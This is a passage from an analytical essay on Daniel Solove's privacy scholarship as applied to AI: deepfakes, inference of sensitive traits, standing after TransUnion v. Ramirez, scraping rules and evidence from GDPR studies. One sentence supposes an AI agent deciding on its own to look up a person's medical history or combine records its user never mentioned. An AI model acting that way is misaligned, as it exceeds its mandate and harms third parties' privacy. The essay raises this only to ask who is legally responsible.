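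Solove agrees with Dwork and Mulligan that giving people control over their data is not enough, but he disagrees with them about whether privacy law should address the remaining harms. In Dana's case, it should probably address some of them. A privacy regulator would ask whether the tool may infer an illness from her posts at all, and a discrimination regulator would ask whether it screens out people who are ill. An employer could pass either test and fail the other. Angel and Calo make a similar point about algorithmic hiring, so the two sides are closer on actual cases than their argument about definitions suggests.

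Goldman and Solove differ more on who should be in charge of AI governance. Goldman quotes Omer Tene, a privacy lawyer, who asked whether a board made up overwhelmingly of privacy people should oversee an AI governance program. Solove worries more about separating AI governance from privacy. He says data security split off from privacy in the early 2000s, which often made personal data less safe. He was still promoting unified governance in November 2026, in *How AI Relates to Privacy*, an interview with the consultant Amy Worley. She argues that a company's privacy, security and AI teams all work with the same data, whatever each calls it. This is a good reason for those teams to work together, but it doesn't answer Tene, because it gives no reason for privacy specialists to lead.

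### Deepfakes

Deepfakes are a hard case for nearly everyone in this debate. A fake sexual image reveals no true fact about the person in it, and its maker may never have watched her or broken a confidence. Solove says deepfakes therefore fall outside Angel and Calo's definition of privacy and many traditional ones. He would classify most of them as distortion, because they mislead people about someone, and as appropriation, because they use someone's identity for another person's purposes.

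Benjamin Sobel tests Solove's privacy taxonomy against deepfakes in *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, a 2026 law review article that Solove discusses. Some deepfakes carry a disclaimer or are obviously fake, so they deceive nobody and the category of distortion doesn't apply. Sobel concludes that appropriation comes closest but that deepfakes don't fit any category precisely.

Solove answers that these are a small share of deepfakes, and that appropriation covers them anyway. Appropriation was the first privacy tort in American law after Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed a right to privacy in 1890, and many of the cases involved pictures that were neither secret nor embarrassing. The wrong was using someone's identity without permission. He borrows from Mary Anne Franks and Ari Waldman, who write that fake pornography turns people into objects of sexual entertainment against their will,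 which a disclaimer doesn't change.

The choice of category can affect whom a law protects. A law that requires labels on AI-generated images treats deepfakes as distortion, and it would not help a woman whose face appears in a clearly labelled sexual fake. A law based on appropriation could help her, because liability would depend on whether she had agreed to the use of her face.

It also reveals a weakness in how Lee and colleagues adapted Solove's taxonomy. They merged appropriation into distortion, but Sobel's labelled fakes involve appropriation without distortion. Anyone using the merged category could easily overlook appropriation, the part of the taxonomy that best explains what is wrong with these fakes.

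The imprecise fit doesn't weaken Solove's theory much, since he never claimed that each problem belongs to exactly one category, but it is a reason not to treat his list as a finished checklist. Lee and colleagues put deepfake pornography under exposure, Sobel puts deepfakes nearest to appropriation, and Solove uses both appropriation and distortion. Careful readers of the same taxonomy can disagree about where a case belongs, and so about which remedy to try first.

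### Whether the argument depends on AI being unintelligent

In his 2025 article, Solove says machine learning algorithms can simulate intelligence but "are not actually intelligent". He describes AI as essentially math plus data, and quotes the data journalist Meredith Broussard's view that machine learning means getting better at programmed, routine tasks.

"Routine" is no longer an accurate description. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems are new every year, and each requires a full written proof. Models have become considerably more capable since then, though whether any of this involves understanding is still debatable.

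Most of Solove's argument holds without the claim. Dana loses the interview whether the tool understands illness or only matches patterns, and the same rules on inference would protect her. Solove's warning against misleading metaphors is also still somewhat useful, because people who imagine AI as an independent mind may forget to ask which company chose to deploy it.

More capable systems raise doubts about two parts of his argument. One is his claim that AI's privacy problems are existing problems, "just enhanced". But Solove says of public records that with easier access "a difference in quantity becomes a difference in quality". If that is true of moving records from a courthouse to the internet, it could also be true of a system that can investigate anyone as thoroughly as a skilled researcher for very little money. Surveillance and aggregation would still be the right names for what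 it does, but rules written when such investigations were expensive might not be enough.

The other problem is responsibility. Solove's proposals place duties on organisations that decide how to use data, but an AI agent working on a broad instruction may decide on its own to look up someone's medical history or combine records that its user never mentioned. Solove's categories of secondary use and aggregation describe those actions well enough, but they don't determine whether the user, the company that deployed the agent or the developer of the model should be responsible for them. On this question, AI may need the special consideration that Solove allows for.

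## Whether substantive rules would work and what they would cost

Even if privacy law is the right place to deal with AI's harms, someone still has to write rules that work. Solove wants substantive rules, which limit what organisations may do with data whether or not people have consented. His most recent argument for them, in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026), is that AI undermines existing laws in two ways when it infers facts about people.

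### The inference problem

A privacy notice is supposed to tell people what they are sharing. Solove uses the American retailer Target to show how this fails. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that Target had used an algorithm to work out which customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. Customers thought they were revealing only what they had bought. Opt-in consent wouldn't have helped, because they would have been agreeing to the collection of their purchase data. A longer notice can't solve the problem either if the company doesn't yet know what a later model will find in the data.

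Inference also undermines lists of sensitive data, because data that isn't on the list can reveal information that is. Lotion purchases, for example, can reveal a pregnancy, which is health information. In 2022 the EU's highest court considered a Lithuanian law that put declarations of interests online, including the names of spouses. It held that a spouse's name can count as sensitive data because it can reveal sexual orientation. By that reasoning a great deal of ordinary data is sensitive, and Solove (2024) concludes in *Data Is What Data Does* that most organisations are already processing vast amounts of data illegally.

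There is good evidence that machines can make such inferences, though some of the figures are easy to misread. Solove cites an overview of 327 studies, which inferred age, income, religion, health and much else. He also reports that researchers used Facebook likes to infer race with 95% accuracy, political party with 85% and drug use with 65%. These figures match a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, where they give the chance that the model could tell apart two people, one from each group, not the share of all people it classified correctly. Random guessing would score 50%, so the result for drug use is poor.

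Language models are much better at this. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess facts such as where they lived and what they earned. Its first guess matched the judgments of human readers about 85% of the time, though those readers could have been wrong about the users. GPT-4 did this at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labour.

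An essay in Tech Policy Press adds that rights to see, correct or delete data don't cover a model's ability to produce inferences, because there may be no stored record to correct. It recommends regulating that ability directly, partly through enforceable impact assessments.

This is a strong argument against relying on notices, but it also counts against relying on risk assessments. If nobody can predict what a model will infer, the person assessing its risks can't either. A rule on use is less vulnerable because by the time the hiring tool described earlier marks Dana down for a suspected illness, the inference exists and the law can forbid acting on it.

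### Measuring harm

Under Solove's proposal, someone has to decide which uses are harmful. Solove admits that this is difficult and quotes scholars with serious doubts. Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, warns that risk regulation often handles individual harms badly when people can't quantify them or don't agree about them. Josephine Wolff, William Lehr and Christopher Yoo think it is nearly impossible to meaningfully assess the risks of general-purpose AI. They were all writing about AI regulation in general, but their doubts apply to Solove's proposal too.

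Every way of organising the assessments has a drawback. A company that keeps its assessment private may do it carelessly and ignore the result, while one that has to publish may treat it as public relations. Review before release comes close to a licensing system and slows innovation, but review after release may come too late. Much of the burden of Solove's approach depends on these choices, which he leaves open.

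Courts may also refuse to recognise a harm at all, as the Supreme Court did in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ran a credit check, saw an alert that his name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and refused to sell to him. TransUnion, the credit agency, had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files.

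The Court allowed damages claims for the 1,853 people whose files TransUnion had sent to potential creditors, but rejected the other 6,332 people's claims over the false alerts. The majority compared their files to a defamatory letter left in its writer's desk drawer. It held that a risk of future harm alone is not enough for a damages claim in federal court.

Solove and Danielle Citron replied that the Court had misunderstood the harm and overridden Congress, which had given people the right to sue. "Privacy Harms" argues that whether plaintiffs must prove harm should depend on the purpose of the lawsuit. The requirement makes sense in suits meant to compensate victims, but in suits meant to deter companies from breaking the law, it mostly protects the companies that break it.

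I find this convincing as policy, but the decision still binds federal courts, which is a particular problem for a law based on risk. Even if a statute forbade unreasonable risks to privacy, people exposed to one might be unable to sue for damages in federal court until they were harmed. Regulators can still impose penalties, and, as Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in his dissent, state courts can hear cases that federal courts turn away.

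Solove has little confidence in the regulators. He says in an interview, *Daniel Solove on Privacy, Technology, and the Rule of Law* (Hendrix, 2025), that companies have learned that the worst they can expect for breaking privacy law is a light penalty. On his TeachPrivacy blog, he calls enforcement probably the most important part of a privacy law and argues that private lawsuits are essential to it. *TransUnion* therefore weakens the kind of enforcement he most wants to add.

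The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone draws a different lesson from the case. In a discussion of his work, published on the law blog Balkinization (2024), he asks how people can foresee privacy harms when judges struggle to see them afterwards. He means this as a criticism of consent, but companies assessing their own risks have much the same problem.

Companies also need to know their duties in advance. Solove compares good regulation to a building code, which requires a building to survive an earthquake without dictating the whole design. But engineers can calculate whether a beam will hold, and nobody has a similar test for an unreasonable risk to privacy. Data security law already relies on a vague duty to take reasonable precautions, and companies have learned what it means from settlements and guidance. A duty to avoid harmful uses could develop similarly, but it would take years, and the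 uncertainty would be hardest on small companies.

### Consent, rights and lists

Consent rules and lists of sensitive data are easier to administer than substantive rules. A company can check whether a customer ticked a box or whether medical records are on a list.

In *The Case for Data Privacy Rights (Or 'Please, a Little Optimism')*, Kaminski defends individual rights against their critics in general. She accepts that the critics have a point and that rights aren't enough by themselves. But she thinks a privacy law needs them, because they reflect what many people understand privacy to be and form part of how the law governs companies. She adds that they may help a statute survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

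Solove doesn't want to abolish rights either. In *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, he calls them an important part of regulation that lawmakers rely on too heavily. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Doomed Quest for Individual Privacy* (2023), he would keep the right to correct records as an occasional backstop and rely mainly on large-scale, structural protections. Credit scores show the limits of correction, since Americans can fix errors in their credit files but have no say in how a lender's formula turns an accurate file into a score. With AI, a person would also need data about millions of other people to understand the result, and no company could hand over that data without violating those people's privacy.

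Kaminski and Solove are therefore close to agreement. A law could forbid employers from using guesses about illness and also give Dana the right to see what the hiring tool inferred, which would help her find out whether an employer had broken the rule.

People who defend consent on principle disagree with Solove more deeply. A post on Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, criticizes another writer's proposal on location tracking as paternalistic. It argues that privacy is subjective and that people who want a service should be free to trade data for it. The post supports this by quoting Solove's acknowledgment that the right choices about privacy aren't always clear. Solove takes this objection seriously enough to keep a weakened form of consent. But the objection is weaker when a company infers something the customer never knew was part of the trade.

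Solove is more critical of lists of sensitive data. He called them a "dead end" in 2024, and his recent essay on neural data argues that protecting such data isn't enough. Still, although the lists can't deal with inference, they give medical records clear protection while regulators work out what counts as a harmful use.

### Scraping as a test case

Solove and Hartzog's *The Great Scrape* (2025) applies substantive rules to one practice, scraping personal data from websites, so it is easier to test than the general theory. Clearview AI, for example, scraped more than three billion images to build a facial recognition system that police forces use. Solove and Hartzog argue that scraping personal data violates almost every principle of privacy law, but they don't want to ban it. Search engines, journalists and researchers depend on scraping. A ban would also help the biggest platforms, which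 could train AI on the data they already hold.

Solove and Hartzog reject consent as a solution because websites would get it by making users click "accept", then sell the data through deals users had no part in. They would instead treat scraping personal data as a privilege that scrapers have to justify.

Under their proposal, a scraper would first have to show that scraping was necessary to further the public interest. The benefits to society would have to outweigh the risks and be at least proportionate to the scraper's gains. The scraper could make a profit, but mere convenience (their example is "workplace efficiencies") would not be enough, which would probably rule out Dana's hiring tool. The process for deciding which uses are legitimate would have to be open and represent the people affected. Privacy law's normal protections would still apply to the data, even though it is public.

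Solove and Hartzog suggest that lawmakers could add simple rules, such as a ban on scraping for biometric purposes and safe harbours for academics and journalists. These rules would give companies and researchers the certainty that a general public-interest test lacks. Websites would also have to protect personal data against scraping that wasn't in the public interest, for instance by detecting bots and blocking their addresses.

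Regulators have already moved towards that last duty. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Scraping Battles* describes a joint statement in which twelve regulators set out seven safeguards for social media companies. But it also reports that courts are siding with scrapers, including in a case where Meta failed to stop the company Bright Data from harvesting personal profiles. A website could therefore face pressure to prevent scraping but have limited power to sue the scrapers.

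The main objection from researchers is that scraping lets them study things they otherwise couldn't. Pluralistic's *How To Think About Scraping*, which discusses scraping in general, gives the example of linguistics, which for most of its history focused on formal writing because recording ordinary speech cost too much. A safe harbour would probably protect a university linguist, but an independent researcher might not qualify. Exploratory work would be even harder to justify, since Solove and Hartzog want the benefits to be "specific, compelling, grounded in reality", and a researcher may not know what a dataset will show until she has studied it.

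Competition is a bigger problem for the proposal. Websites could keep using their own data for harmless purposes if they also allowed collection in the public interest. This would open up some data, but a start-up would still have to justify collecting the kind of data that Meta or Google already has. It also isn't clear whether training a general-purpose model would count as being in the public interest. The same model could help both a doctor and a fraudster, so the strength of its developer's case would depend on which uses the regulator counted.

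The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that scraping is just automated browsing, because it records what a human visitor could record by hand. Solove and Hartzog reply that the difference in scale makes scraping different in kind. No company could afford to build Clearview's database by copying one photograph at a time. Their reply is a good answer to the claim that scraping doesn't affect privacy.

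Rules that restrict scraping might not be constitutional in the United States. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using pharmacy records for marketing but allowed other uses, such as research. The Court objected that the law discriminated by content and speaker. A rule that let universities scrape but not advertisers could fail for the same reason. Kaminski suggests that individual rights might help, but that is uncertain here because Vermont's law let doctors consent to the marketing use and the Court still struck it down.

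A narrower rule might better withstand a free speech challenge. In 2021 an Illinois court let a case against Clearview continue under the state's biometric privacy law, despite the company's free speech defence. That law covers most private companies that collect faceprints, whatever their purpose. The ban on biometric scraping is therefore probably the safest part of Solove and Hartzog's proposal, and the open-ended public-interest test is probably the most vulnerable.

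### The effect on innovation

Critics of privacy regulation also say that it suppresses innovation. A 2024 report to the European Commission by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned that EU rules could exclude European companies from early AI innovations. Economists have produced better evidence by studying what happened after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, though they were not replying to Solove.

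In a 2018 paper on the short-run effects of the GDPR, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman estimated that, relative to the United States, the number of weekly venture capital deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. The study covered only the first few months, so some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators behaved. A boom in American investment would also make the EU look worse by comparison.

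In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps on Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users. The fall in new apps matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will become popular. However, the GDPR affected developers around the world, so the study had no clean comparison group.

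Mert Demirer and colleagues found in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024) that two years after the GDPR, EU firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms. They estimated that compliance had raised the cost of data by about 20%. The extra cost is a burden, but the fall in storage is partly what the law was meant to achieve.

Not every study finds an effect. Ran Zhuo and colleagues (2021) found no measurable change in the agreements by which internet networks connect to each other. But those agreements have little to do with personal data, so the result is weak evidence about apps or AI.

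Solove answers the innovation argument in *On Privacy and Technology* (2025), a short book for general readers. He also responds to the claims that law is too slow and that policymakers lack the expertise to regulate technology, a claim close to Goldman's complaint about privacy experts. In a passage he quotes in TeachPrivacy's *Privacy and AI Deregulation is the Wrong Answer*, he says many organisations spend "a pittance" on privacy compliance as a share of their profits. He adds that Silicon Valley has thrived despite California's strong privacy laws, high taxes and restrictive business rules.

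These replies are weak. Google's spending on compliance may be a small share of its profits, but that doesn't show that a start-up without profits could afford to comply. In a 2022 study of the GDPR, Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente found that small technology companies bore the heaviest losses while the largest were mostly unaffected. California's main consumer privacy law took effect in 2020, long after Google and Facebook had become giants, so Silicon Valley's success can't show that such laws are harmless.

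Solove also relies on Columbia law professor Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's shortage of big technology companies on difficulties raising money and on punitive bankruptcy laws. Solove adds other conditions for innovation, such as attracting foreign talent and funding universities. This plausibly explains why Europe was behind before the GDPR. But it doesn't rebut studies that found a further decline afterwards, since the GDPR could have added to Europe's existing problems.

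He is more persuasive when he says regulation steers innovation. In the interview with Hendrix, he recalls that sellers once put formaldehyde in milk to hide that it had spoiled, and babies died. Carmakers used to say safer cars were too expensive and customers didn't want them. Regulation made both products safer, and seatbelts and airbags are innovations too. The GDPR studies count lost apps and investment, but they don't put a value on the privacy people gained or on products companies redesigned to use less data.

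The GDPR cost figures also come from a law that differs from the one Solove wants. He thinks the GDPR relies too heavily on consent and individual rights. Rules focused on harmful uses might cost companies less, because they could spend less on collecting consent. They might also cost more, because companies would have to stop some profitable uses of data that people now agree to by clicking through consent notices. Nobody has tested this, so the GDPR figures suggest that his proposals could be costly but can't be used to estimate how much they would cost.

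Solove's *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King* (2026) is about who pays when things go wrong. The title refers to a Netflix series about private tiger parks. If a tiger escapes and mauls someone, its keeper is strictly liable, meaning he has to pay even if he was careful. Solove complains that AI companies may release dangerous systems with hardly any outside control. He quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company warns that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

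The essay is about AI safety, including cyberattacks and deaths, and has no figures to compare with those in the GDPR studies. But it does show that counting only the costs of regulation leaves out any harm that companies cause but don't pay for. The victims bear that cost, and it doesn't appear in the companies' accounts.

Strict liability would be harder to apply to privacy violations than to a tiger attack. The victim of a tiger attack is obvious, but a person may never learn that a model marked her as ill. AI agents also often lack a single, obvious keeper who could be held liable, as a tiger's keeper can be.
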